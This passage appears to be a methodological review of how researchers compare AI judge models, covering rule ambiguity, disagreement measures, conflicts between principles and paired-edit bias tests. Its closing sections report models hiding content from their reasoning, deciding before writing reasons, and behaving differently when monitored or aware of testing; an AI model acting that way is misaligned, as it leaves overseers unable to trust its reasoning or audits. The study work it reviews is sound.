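4. They kept only the conversations on which the narrow and broad verdicts were opposite.
5. They scored each of these +1 if the unguided verdict matched the broad one and −1 if it matched the narrow one, and took the average.

For example, if the two instructions lead to opposite verdicts on 200 of 1,000 conversations, and the unguided verdict matches the one from the broad instruction on 150 of those, the model's leaning is (150 − 50)/200 = +0.5. The test doesn't require an answer key because it compares each model only with itself. But the score leaves out the other 800 conversations, where both instructions lead to the same verdict, so even a strong leaning may affect few verdicts.

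All five models tended toward broad readings on average, some more strongly than others, but the direction varied by rule. Most readings were broad for the rule on existential risks and for one about supporting "life, liberty, and personal security". Most models tended toward narrow readings of a rule against toxicity, racism and sexism, and of one against offending non-Western cultural traditions.

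These four examples also fit a simpler explanation, that the models tend to answer "complies". For example, a response that gives a soup recipe does nothing to minimize existential risks, so it breaks that rule read literally, but it is consistent with the rule's purpose. Prohibitions tend to work the other way. Almost every response complies with a prohibition read literally, but a careless joke may go against its purpose. A model that usually answers "complies" would therefore seem to read duties by their purpose and prohibitions literally. Counting how often each reading leads to "complies" would help to separate the two explanations.

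On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one of the five models disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The most disputed rule was that a response must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality". The models were unanimous on it in only 6% of conversations, compared with 76% for a rule about opposing torture and slavery.

The models probably don't disagree about the equality rule because some read it broadly and others narrowly. He and colleagues also had one of the five models, Qwen2.5 32B, judge 1,000 conversations under 12 different interpretive instructions. Its verdicts varied least on the equality rule, even though that rule divided the five models most. The models may instead disagree about whether a response complies with a rule that has nothing to do with it, such as the equality rule when the user asked for help with a spreadsheet.

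Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, detect when a policy does not cover a case by asking separately whether the policy permits the case and whether it prohibits it. For example, if a policy says students cannot use AI for homework and a student uses AI to quiz herself, a reader may answer no to both questions. He and colleagues' test would hide this gap in the policy because it asks only one yes-or-no question.

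### What an entropy score leaves out

He and colleagues measure disagreement by entropy, as Mo and colleagues did for translations, but calculate it from the shares of the panel that give each verdict and use logarithms to base 2. With five models and two possible verdicts, a unanimous panel scores 0, a 4–1 split scores 0.72 and a 3–2 split scores 0.97. The table shows the average for the five most disputed rules, first with no guidance and then with every model following the same interpretive instruction:

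| The response must... | No guidance | Broad | Narrow | Lowest of the 12 instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| recognize a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| minimize assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| show caution | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.42 |

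Telling the models which reading to use usually reduced disagreement, so differences in default reading were probably part of the cause. But much disagreement remained even when all five models had the same instruction, and no single instruction worked best for every rule. On the rule about humanity's benefit, most of the instructions also created disagreement in conversations where the models had been unanimous. Unlike the unguided prompts, the guided prompts also told the models that many rules contain ambiguities a judge must resolve.

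Average entropy doesn't show which models disagree, so it can miss consistent differences between particular systems. If models A to E judge 100 conversations, and exactly two of them find a violation in each, the average entropy is 0.97 regardless of which two they are. If the two are always D and E, the difference is completely systematic, because D and E find a violation in every conversation and the others never do. If each of the ten possible pairs finds the violation in ten conversations, every model finds violations in 40 conversations, and none is stricter than another.

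Comparing the models' verdicts in pairs shows the difference. In the first version, D and E always agree, and neither ever agrees with A. In the second, any two models agree on 40 conversations. He and colleagues' entropy scores therefore measure how much room a rule leaves for disagreement, but not whether two particular models differ consistently. Their test of default leaning is more useful for that because it tracks each model separately.

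The scores don't separate noise from stable differences either. Each model answered once, always using its most probable token, so a model with a 51% chance of "yes" looks as sure as one with a 99% chance.

With repeated runs, a formula from Dong and colleagues can divide the disagreement into two parts. Let $x_k$ be the share of runs in which system $k$ finds a violation, $\bar{x}$ the average over all $\ell$ systems, and $s^2$ the variance of $x_k$ between systems. Then

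$$4\bar{x}(1-\bar{x}) = \frac{4}{\ell}\sum_{k=1}^{\ell} x_k(1-x_k) + 4s^2$$

The left side measures total disagreement about a case, from 0 to 1. On the right, the first term is the disagreement within each system's own answers, and the second is the disagreement between systems. The total is 0.96 if five systems each find a violation in 40% of runs, and also if two of them always find one and three never do. All of the disagreement is in the first term in the former case and in the second term in the latter. Dong and colleagues calculate $x_k$ from the paired questions about permitting and prohibiting, not from repeated runs. The formula covers one case at a time, so a researcher still has to check whether the same systems take the same side from case to case.

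In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) had six models read short written principles and vote on which of two responses each principle favoured, then repeated the runs. When two different models both considered a principle relevant, they voted the same way 72.2% of the time, compared with 80.5% for two runs of the same model. Clifford and colleagues conclude that a substantial part of the disagreement reflects real differences in how models interpret the principles.

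That seems right, but noise accounted for more of the disagreement. Different models disagreed on 27.8% of votes, while two runs of the same model disagreed on 19.5%. The extra 8.3 points are half the maximum mean discrepancy for two-way choices, so they equal the average of $(p-q)^2$, where $p$ and $q$ are the rates at which two models favour the first response. The typical gap between models is therefore about 29 percentage points. That is large, but a study with one run per model would have mixed the 8.3 points with more than twice as much noise.

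### Choosing between rules that conflict

A clear rule can still leave a system with a choice when it conflicts with another rule. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) calls this room for choice "alignment discretion" and proposes ways to measure how annotators use it. An annotator here is a person or model that picks the better of two responses.

They took two collections of response pairs that people had already compared, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and a safety collection called PKU-SafeRLHF. They also took 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". For each pair and each principle, GPT-4o decided which response followed the principle better, or that neither did. Every pair then falls into one of three classes:

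- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours one response, and none favours the other.
- **Conflict:** some principle favours each response.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either response.

Conflict occurred in about 15% to 20% of pairs. In these, an annotator has to let some principle win. Buyl and colleagues record how often each principle wins against each other one and convert the results into priority weights, much as chess ratings summarize wins and losses. If $w_c$ and $w_{c'}$ are an annotator's weights for two principles, the predicted chance that the annotator sides with $c$ over $c'$ is

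$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_c-w_{c'})}}$$

Equal weights mean an even chance, and a difference of 1 means a 73% chance. "Discretion discrepancy" is the share of principle pairs that two annotators rank in opposite order. 21 principles make 210 pairs, and two random rankings would differ on about half.

Where the principles agree, the annotator has no need for discretion. Buyl and colleagues therefore call it "arbitrariness" when an annotator picks the response that a consensus opposes. They report these figures for the human annotators and for three commercial models:

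| | Arbitrariness, HH-RLHF | Arbitrariness, PKU | Discrepancy from humans, HH-RLHF | Discrepancy from humans, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.65% | 0.93% | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |

GPT-4o's near-zero arbitrariness shows only that its overall choices match its own reading of the principles, because GPT-4o also decided what each principle favoured. It is not evidence that GPT-4o follows the principles better than people do. Buyl and colleagues point this out. The same problem affects the other rows. Claude's 9.3% and DeepSeek's 15.6% measure how far each departs from GPT-4o's reading, and a different reference model might reverse their order.

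"Arbitrary" is also a strong word for what the measure counts. A consensus may mean only that one principle mildly favors a response and the other 20 favor neither. A person who prefers the other response may have a good reason that the principles don't cover.

On HH-RLHF, the human annotators gave high priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and low priority to being helpful. The three commercial models mostly put democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views at the top. DeepSeek ranked helpfulness higher than the other two did, which may explain why its order of priorities on this set was no closer to people's than a random order would be. These priority weights are a little harder to interpret than they look, because GPT-4o also decides which principles are in conflict. If Claude had a broader idea of cruelty than GPT-4o, for example, it would reject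 responses that GPT-4o does not consider cruel. The calculation would attribute those rejections to some other principle, so a difference in interpretation would look like a difference in priorities.

One remedy is to ask each system what each principle favours and compare those answers with its overall choices. Clifford and colleagues did something similar. They had a model judge pairs of responses using a full list of principles, then compared the results with a simple majority vote across the individual principles. The two methods agreed only 73.4% of the time. A list of principles does not specify how to combine them, so the judge has to decide.

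### The stress test of OpenAI's specification

Zhang and colleagues also studied conflicts between principles, using 300,000 requests that each force a choice between two values. They drew the values from a list of 3,307 that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. A model wrote a request for each sampled pair, then two more versions in which the user already strongly favours one of the two values.

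Twelve models answered, and Claude 4 Opus scored the responses. For each of the two values it first wrote a scale of seven possible strategies, from 0 (extreme opposition to the value) to 6 (extreme support), and then placed every response on the scale. The disagreement score for request $x$ is the standard deviation of the scores on whichever value divides the models more:

$$D(x) = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \mathrm{STD}(r_1^v, \ldots, r_{12}^v)$$

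where $r_i^v$ is model $i$'s score for value $v$. Zhang and colleagues count a score of at least 1.5 as high disagreement. Six models at 2 and six at 5 would just reach it. A single dissenter reaches it only by going to the opposite extreme: eleven models at 0 and one at 6 score about 1.7, but eleven at 0 and one at 5 score about 1.4.

The researchers then tested whether disagreement points to faults in the rulebook. Five OpenAI models had answered the requests, and three judge models checked their responses against OpenAI's full specification. A response failed if most judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous. All five models failed on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and on 5.1% of requests where they disagreed strongly with one another. The rate was 0.7% in the lowest range of disagreement and 9.7% in the highest.

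Zhang and colleagues argue that if very different responses all break the specification, the specification is probably at fault. In some cases they found that its principles contradict each other. Giving out risky information may breach a safety principle, and refusing may breach the principle of assuming good intentions.

The statistics support this argument less strongly than the examples do. At least one of the five models failed on 23.9% of random requests and 82.1% of high-disagreement requests, so failures of every kind became more common. Among requests with at least one failure, the share where all five models failed rose only from 4.6% to 6.2%. Selecting requests with high disagreement is a good way to find ones where models break the rules, but for most of those requests the judges still accepted at least one response.

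The result also depends heavily on how the judges' verdicts are combined. If one judge's objection is enough to fail a response, the share of the requests with the most disagreement on which all five models fail rises from 9.7% to 49.4%.

### Whether one judge was stricter

The three judges agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement among several judges) of 0.42. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the responses and the other two flagged about 36% each, yet Zhang and colleagues write that no judge was consistently strict or lenient.

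The published rates are enough to test that remark. The responses that only Claude flagged and those that only o3 flagged must add up to the 32.5% on which the two disagreed, and differ by the 12.6-point gap between their totals, which makes them 22.5% and 9.9%. The other pairs work the same way:

| Judges | Agreed | Only the first flagged | Only the second flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 | 67.5% | 22.5% | 9.9% |
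| Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.6% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 | 76.8% | 12.1% | 11.1% |

Claude was the strictest judge on average. In about 70% of its disagreements with each of the other judges, Claude flagged the response and the other judge did not. McNemar's statistic for Claude and o3 is about 244, far above the 3.84 threshold that would suggest a difference. The 5,000 responses are not fully independent, because several models answered the same requests, but even a fifth of that statistic would be very strong evidence of a difference.

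The remark is still right in a narrower sense. Claude flagged more responses overall, but in about 30% of the disagreements only o3 objected, so the judges also differed about particular principles. In one disagreement, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. Claude objected that leaving out established theories sacrifices accuracy, while o3 accepted the response because it contained nothing false. In another, o3 objected that an explanation of how a bank might assess loan applicants lacked a disclaimer about financial advice, while Claude accepted it as educational.

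It is unclear how much of this disagreement is noise, because the study describes no repeated runs. Noise alone could not make the disagreements between Claude and o3 so lopsided, but it could account for many of those in the less common direction. It could also, in principle, account for nearly all of the disagreement between Gemini and o3, which was evenly split. In Clifford and colleagues' experiment, two runs of one model disagreed on almost a fifth of votes. Zhang and colleagues' own check attributed most disagreements to interpretation. This is useful evidence, but a judge can give a sensible reason for a verdict that it would reverse on the next run.

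The comparison of the twelve responding models has the same gap. Similar patterns across several Claude models or several OpenAI models are unlikely to be random, but a single model's unusual answer to one request could be random. The scoring prompt also included the name of the model that wrote each response, so Claude 4 Opus's scores may partly reflect what it had learned about those models. Hiding the names would have been an easy way to check this.

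### One rule alone or among 57

He and colleagues showed their judges one rule at a time, while Zhang and colleagues supplied a whole specification. A follow-up from the first group suggests that this choice matters a great deal. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) simplified OpenAI's specification to 57 rules and had six judge models assess 500 conversations, five times each. The judges saw each rule separately in some runs and all 57 together in others.

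Depending on the judge, between 65% and 79% of the rules had a significantly different violation rate when the judge was given one rule at a time than when it was given all 57. The judges were almost always more lenient with the full set. In one conversation, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the response called it generally safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 marked this as a violation when given only the rule against regulated advice, but marked no violations when given all 57 rules.

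Liao and colleagues call a judge inconsistent if its verdict on the full set differs from the verdict that its separate answers imply. They code "yes, a violation" as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "no" as 0. Since breaking any rule breaks the set, the verdict on the set should equal the highest of the separate verdicts:

$$Y_C(s) = \max_{c_i \in C} Y_{c_i}(s)$$

Judges violated this equation on roughly 10% to 30% of conversations when the set had two rules, and on 40% to 80% when it had 57. When the judges had to list a verdict on every rule before giving an overall verdict, the overall verdict almost always matched the list. The violations therefore came from changes in the verdicts on individual rules, not from mistakes in combining them.

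Some of the increase in inconsistency with more rules may come from noise. If a judge wrongly reports a violation in 1% of its separate answers, independently each time, the chance of at least one false report is 2% with two rules and 44% with 57. The judge would then look inconsistent even if the surrounding rules had no effect on it. Noise does not explain the shift towards leniency on individual rules, which Liao and colleagues measured over all 500 conversations and repeated runs.

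The shift may not be a mistake, since lawyers also read a provision in light of the text around it. Liao and colleagues object that a judge model does this silently, so a rule meant to be absolute may become one consideration among many. Comparing two systems is difficult because the amount of inconsistency varied so much between judges. System A could be stricter than system B on a rule shown alone but more lenient on the same rule within a full specification.

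### Whether the rule or the system is at fault

When two systems disagree about a rule, the fault may lie in the rule, in one of the systems or in neither. Clifford and colleagues say that disagreement does not make any judge wrong, and treat it as a sign of how much the text leaves open. But some disagreement is hard to attribute to the text. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) examined cases in which a judge's verdict on an AI agent's behaviour changed after the safety policy was reworded. Depending on the model, 53% to 72% of these reversals could be explained by an ambiguous case or by new wording that was only nearly equivalent. Another 18% to 43% occurred on clear cases under wording certified as equivalent. In one of these, a verdict that had stayed the same over three reruns reversed when an irrelevant exception moved to the front of the policy. The paper treats 43% as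 an upper limit, since moving a clause can change what seems important.

Another approach is to rewrite the rule and see whether the disagreement disappears. He and colleagues trained a model to rewrite rules and used Qwen2.5 32B, under their 12 interpretive instructions, as the panel of judges. Small changes often removed almost all the disagreement. The rule that a response must "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery had an average entropy of 0.265. The revised rule required only that a response "not promote or condone" them, and the entropy fell to 0.027.

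This result doesn't prove that the wording was at fault, because the new rule also demands less. A soup recipe, for example, avoids promoting torture without opposing it. Most of the seven people who compared the two versions thought the revision mostly preserved the meaning. They were less satisfied with revisions from a simpler method, which prompted a model without training it. That method turned a rule about minimizing long-term risks to humanity into a requirement to include an original song or rhyme that promotes positive behaviour. Judges can apply that requirement consistently, but it doesn't serve the original rule's purpose.

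More detailed wording can also produce agreement on the wrong answer. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) asked models which requirements an automatic checker could verify. More specific guidance reduced the share of contested cases by 30.9 percentage points for the EU's AI Act and by 19.6 points for the rules of FINRA, which regulates American brokers. Accuracy improved on some requirements, but the paper concludes that the guidance mostly suppressed disagreement without resolving it, and moved the models closer to one another and further from the correct answer. It measured accuracy against the checking method that each set of rules assigns to a requirement, which is open to dispute in some cases.

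Liao and colleagues further trained one judge, Gemma 4 31B, to make its verdicts on the full set match its separate verdicts. This cut its inconsistency from 71% to 38% of conversations. Revising the rules without changing the judge also helped. Two revised sets, both of which stated which rules take priority, made 18% and 21% of conversations consistent and made 4% inconsistent. Liao and colleagues infer that both the judge's reasoning and the design of the rules contribute to the inconsistency. The experiment does not show that the separate verdicts were correct, and Liao and colleagues note that training the judge to make its separate verdicts match those on the full set would have been equally valid.

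Sometimes the ambiguity is deliberate. Dong and colleagues point out that open wording lets a law adapt to new technology and lets people who share a goal postpone an argument about details. Someone still has to decide the hard cases. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) argues that forcing a model to give a verdict on such a case leaves a value judgment to the model, and then makes that judgment look as if it followed from the rule. Letting judges answer "unsure", as Liao and colleagues did, at least lets them leave the decision to someone else.

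## Experiments that change one detail of the input

A researcher can test a system without knowing the correct answers by changing one detail of the input and comparing the system's two outputs. For example, if an applicant's religion should not affect a loan decision, then changing only the religion should leave the decision the same. The researcher can check this without knowing whether the applicant deserves the loan.

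This design requires someone to decide in advance which details are irrelevant. Few people would dispute that religion is irrelevant to a loan, but other details are less clear. A lender might reasonably take a carelessly written application as a sign of a careless borrower, and an employer might welcome a Spanish speaker even if the job description never mentions languages. If two systems respond differently to such a detail, one of them may be biased, or the two may apply different criteria for a good applicant. The experiment only measures how a detail affects each system's decisions, so it can't determine whether that detail should matter.

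### A pipeline for finding unverbalized biases

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people who oversee them often rely on that text. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built an automated search for "unverbalized biases", which are influences on a model's decisions that are missing from that text. They use "bias" descriptively, for any systematic shift in decisions that a detail of the input causes.

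In one example, two loan applications had identical finances and differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. In its reasoning, it described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem when rejecting and a minor one when approving, and never cited religion. Across 2,500 applications, Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

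The search works like this:

1. A program sorts the applications into ten groups of similar ones and picks three from each group.
2. OpenAI's o3 reads these 30 applications and proposes details that might sway a biased person, such as gender or tone. It never sees the answers of the model under test.
3. For each detail, o3 writes one instruction for adding it and one for removing it. GPT-4.1 mini follows them to write two versions of each application, and GPT-5.2 rejects details whose edits also change something else.
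4. The model under test judges the original applications. If it cites a detail as a reason in more than 30% of its responses, the program drops that detail.
5. The model judges both versions of each pair, once each. Where its two decisions differ, GPT-5 mini checks whether the reasoning cites the detail, and the program again drops details above 30%.
6. McNemar's test shows whether the flipped decisions favour one version.
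7. The program doubles the number of applications and repeats steps 5 and 6, until the result is clear or the applications run out.

If an experiment tests 100 irrelevant details at the usual 5% threshold, about five would look significant by chance. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore divide the threshold by the number of details tested (the Bonferroni correction), so with 100 details, each needs a p-value below 0.0005.

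Checking the results after every round also gives chance several opportunities to produce a significant one. The remedy, which the authors borrow from clinical trials, is to require much stronger evidence early on. If $\alpha'$ is the corrected threshold and $t$ is the share of the applications used so far, the threshold at that point is

$$\alpha_t = 2\left(1 - \Phi\left(\frac{z_{\alpha'/2}}{\sqrt{t}}\right)\right)$$

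where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z_{\alpha'/2}$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha'/2$. With 100 details, a result halfway through the data needs a p-value below about one in a million, while a result at the end needs only 0.0005. The program also gives up on a detail if, after at least 25 flipped decisions, its chance of ever reaching significance is below 1%. Stopping early saves about a third of the model calls.

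### Hiring, loans and university admissions

Arcuschin and colleagues ran the search on seven models and three tasks: 1,336 résumés for a software job, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. They found 52 unverbalized biases, whose effects averaged 3.4 percentage points and ranged from 1.5 to 6.0. Every gender effect favoured women, and every racial or ethnic effect favoured the minority group. The search also found influences that earlier audits had not covered. QwQ 32B preferred job applicants who spoke Spanish, and two Gemma models preferred loan applications written in a formal tone.

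The largest effect in the loan task was Claude's 6.0-point preference for applicants from ethnic minorities. In one pair of applications, a janitor reported an income of \$156,564. Claude found the income suspicious and raised the possibility of fraud when the application described him as Caucasian, but called the income strong and approved the loan when it described him as African American.

Pairs like this are memorable, but each is weak evidence on its own. The model judged each version only once, at a temperature of 0.7, so some decisions flipped by chance. The published effect size and p-value imply that about 150 of the 1,490 pairs flipped, roughly 120 in favour of the minority applicant and 30 against. If noise is equally likely to flip a decision either way, it accounts for about 60 of the 150. The overall preference is well established, but nobody can tell from a single pair whether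 noise caused the flip.

A third of the 95% confidence intervals in the paper include zero, even though the effects passed a much stricter test. This is probably because the intervals use a formula for two separate groups of applicants, which ignores the pairing. For Claude's 6.0-point effect, the published interval runs from 2.7 to 9.3 points, while one that used the pairing would run from about 4.4 to 7.6.

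Strict thresholds reduce the number of biases found, but they tend to exaggerate the size of the ones that remain, because an effect is more likely to pass if chance has enlarged it. The effect sizes that Arcuschin and colleagues report may therefore be too large, although the paper describes them as lower bounds because strict thresholds hide borderline cases.

### Why the results tables do not compare the models

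The tables list the details in rows and the models in columns, but a difference across a row doesn't necessarily mean that one model is biased and another is not. In the loan table, the row for religious affiliation has a number only for Claude. The other six cells contain "verb.", which means that those models cited religion too often for it to count as unverbalized. Religion may have affected their decisions less than Claude's, as much, or more, or it may have had no effect. The caption describes the effects in such cells as significant, but the method drops a cited detail before testing its effect.

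The label "n.s." is also ambiguous. Each model had its own search, so the label covers both details that fell short of significance and details that o3 never proposed for the model in question. Of the 131 cells without a number in the three tables, 40 contain "verb." and 91 contain "n.s.", although the caption gives the shares as 83% and 17%.

Grok 4.1 Fast had no unverbalized biases in the admissions task, mainly because it discusses applicants' backgrounds so openly. It mentioned one race-related detail in 67.5% of its responses to the original applications, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In the loan task, it sometimes mentioned an applicant's background and called it irrelevant, which the study's definition still counts as citing it. So its short list of unverbalized biases is not evidence that its decisions depend less on race or gender than other models' do.

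For a fair comparison, a researcher would give every system the same edited pairs, test every detail whether or not the system cites it, and report the size of each detail's effect separately from how often the system mentions that detail.

### The interaction test

Even when two systems are tested on identical pairs, a significant effect in one and a non-significant effect in the other don't show that the systems differ. Suppose a detail shifts each system's decisions by exactly 3 percentage points. With 1,600 pairs, a decision that flips in a fifth of them, and a significance threshold of 0.001, each system has about a 27% chance of a significant result. If the two results are independent, the chance that exactly one is significant is about 40%.

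The same thing can happen with a single model. Arcuschin and colleagues ran the loan search on Gemma 3 12B five times, and the search flagged a preference for ethnic minorities in two of the runs. Comparing one of those two runs with one of the other three would have shown a difference, even though both runs used the same model.

The right test asks whether the effect in system A differs from the effect in system B. Statisticians call such a difference an interaction. For each pair $i$, let $d_{A,i}$ be A's decision with the detail minus its decision without it, where 1 is an approval and 0 a rejection. The result is 1, 0 or −1. Define $d_{B,i}$ in the same way, and let $D_i = d_{A,i} - d_{B,i}$. With $n$ pairs,

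$$z = \frac{\bar{D}}{s_D/\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar{D}$ is the average of the $D_i$ and $s_D$ their standard deviation. If the detail affects both systems equally, $z$ will fall outside ±1.96 only about 5% of the time.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 pairs:

| | Flips towards approval | Flips towards rejection | Effect | McNemar's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60 | 30 | 3.0 points | 10.0 (significant) |
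| System B | 48 | 32 | 1.6 points | 3.2 (not significant) |

The two effects differ by 1.4 points. If the systems' flips are unrelated, the standard error of that difference is about 1.3 points, so $z$ is about 1.1. Two systems with the same true effect would produce a gap this large more than a quarter of the time. A gap of 1.4 points would need about 3,300 pairs to reach significance, more than any of the three tasks had.

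The answer can also depend on how a researcher measures the effect. Suppose a detail raises A's approval rate from 50% to 60% and B's from 90% to 93%. In percentage points, the effect on A is more than three times the effect on B. But the odds of approval rise by a factor of about 1.5 for both, so a logistic regression, which uses odds, would find almost no interaction. Percentage points are better for counting how many applicants a bias affects, while odds are often better for comparing systems that approve very different shares of applicants, because a system that already approves 90% has little room to approve more. It is best to choose the measure before seeing the results.

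### Tests adapted from psychology

Psychologists have long used small changes to a task to study influences that people don't report. The Implicit Association Test, for example, has people sort words using two keys. In one version, "male" shares a key with "career" and "female" with "family". People who associate men with careers tend to be slower and make more mistakes when these pairings are reversed.

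Cohen and Kincaid (2026), in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, adapted this for three models. Each trial showed a word and two pairings, such as "Male + Career" and "Female + Family", and the model had to choose the pairing that matched the word. The correct choice depends only on whether the word belongs to career or family, so swapping "male" and "female" should make no difference. The measure of interference is

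$$\Delta P = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{usual pairing}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{reversed pairing})$$

Refusals can distort this measure. Suppose a system sorts all 80 words correctly under the usual pairing, then refuses eight under the reversed pairing and sorts the other 72 correctly. If refusals count as errors, the system shows 10 points of interference, though it never sorted a word wrongly. Cohen and Kincaid therefore estimate first how often a model gives a valid answer, and then how often its valid answers are correct. In their experiment, every model gave valid answers more than 98% of the time, so the first stage hardly mattered.

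Claude Sonnet 4 showed 8.6 points of interference on career and family words, or about seven words out of 80. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed 1.7 points and GPT-5 showed 0.4. On a second set of words, about science and the arts, the three models showed 2.0, 0.2 and 0.1 points, respectively.

These figures come with 95% credible intervals, ranges that contain the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right. For career and family words, Claude's interval runs from 2.6 to 17.3 points and GPT-5's from −0.3 to 1.7. They don't overlap, so the two models very probably differ. Gemini's interval runs from 0.2 to 4.9 and overlaps Claude's, so the evidence that those two differ is weaker. Cohen and Kincaid's regression includes the interaction between model and pairing, which is the right way to test whether the models differ, but their main results give each model's effect separately. The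 sample was also small, since each model received each word only once per arrangement.

A second study tested general-purpose AI for cognitive biases, mental shortcuts that lead people to predictable mistakes. Sovrano, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Is General-Purpose AI Reasoning Sensitive to Data-Induced Cognitive Biases?*, wrote 16 pairs of software-engineering dilemmas, each with two options. In each pair, one version was neutral and the other added wording that might nudge a person towards the worse option. For the bandwagon effect, the added wording might be that everyone else has chosen the worse option. Language models then expanded these pairs into about 300 for each of eight biases.

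To check that the extra wording didn't change the problem itself, the researchers had both versions translated into Prolog, a programming language for logic. They kept a pair only if both programs reached the same answer in the same number of steps. Three experts reviewed a sample of 120 dilemmas and judged 98.5% of them correct.

Six models, all small or old by now, changed their answers on an average of 5.9% of pairs for anchoring (relying too much on the first piece of information) and 35.3% for hindsight bias (seeing an outcome as predictable once it has happened). The hindsight dilemmas ask whether a decision was appropriate "regardless of the outcome". Without that phrase, many people would accept a bad outcome as some evidence of a bad decision, so a model that changes its answer may be ignoring the phrase or interpreting it loosely. The Prolog check can't distinguish between these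 two explanations, because the researchers had already decided that the outcome was irrelevant.

Systems are hard to compare with this design, partly because Sovrano and colleagues count a flip in either direction, so noise raises the flip rate. A system that gives its usual answer on 90% of runs will flip on 18% of pairs even if the extra wording has no effect. Counting flips towards the suggested option and subtracting flips away from it would avoid this.

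The rates also depend on which model wrote the dilemmas and how complex they are, so two systems are comparable only if they answer the same dilemmas. Every system changed its answer on more than 11% of the anchoring pairs written by a DeepSeek model, but on almost none of those written by two OpenAI models. For five of the eight biases, systems changed their answers more often on more complex dilemmas. For confirmation bias (favouring evidence that fits what one already believes), the rate was 34 percentage points higher on the most complex dilemmas than on the simplest.

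### Edits that change more than one thing

A paired test can only show the effect of the whole edit. One of Arcuschin and colleagues' pairs was meant to vary only the tone, but the casual applicant wanted money for "a nice vacation", while the formal applicant wanted a "much-needed" one for the whole family. Gemma 3 27B approved only the formal version, but it may have been responding to the mention of family rather than the tone. The edit that added Spanish for QwQ also added experience translating documents, which might help any applicant.

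GPT-5.2's check removed 42% of the proposed details for reasons like these, but some flawed edits got through. The check also isn't very precise; its ratings were within one point of people's ratings 80% of the time.

Rewriting the edits tests how much their wording matters. Arcuschin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini produce three new sets of edits for nine details in the hiring task and gave them to Gemma 3 12B, with its temperature at zero. The direction of the effect never changed, and the size typically varied by about 0.6 points. But for one version of the gender edit, the three effects were 2.0, 2.0 and 0.2 points. Variation like that could easily explain a gap between two systems that received different edits.

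Giving both systems the same edits removes that problem, but the ambiguity remains. If one system responds more to the formal applications than the other does, the systems differ, but they may differ in how they treat families and holidays rather than tone. Several edits that vary the tone in different ways would help, because the same accidental change is unlikely to appear in all of them.

### When written reasoning leaves out the real influence

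Paired edits can show that a detail influenced a model's decision even if the model's reasoning never mentions it. It is harder to decide whether the reasoning mentions the detail. Arcuschin and colleagues used GPT-5 mini for this in their search, and its judgments matched people's on 84% of a sample. GPT-5 mini can also miss indirect references, such as when a model cites an activity that is common in one ethnic group.

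Sovrano and colleagues found that the models openly endorsed the biased reasoning in 87% to 99% of their explanations for hyperbolic discounting (preferring a quick reward to a larger later one), but in only 12% to 52% for hindsight bias. Each model graded its own explanations, so part of the variation between models may reflect how strictly they graded.

Recent models depend less on writing their reasoning down. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that allow models to be monitored are weakening, some faster than expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could, without written working, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while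 the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Deciding on a loan application is probably much easier, so a model may be able to decide before it writes any reasons.

AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The test measured what models can do when explicitly instructed, and the report gives no figure for how often they leave content out of their reasoning in ordinary use.

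### Systems that suspect a test

A model may behave differently if it thinks someone is watching or testing it. AISI found that models sometimes change their behaviour when they are monitored, according to 凤凰网科技.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can also affect particular decisions. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a measurement in which Anthropic used a judge model to look for signs inside Claude Mythos 5.2 that such awareness had shaped a concrete choice. These signs appeared in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

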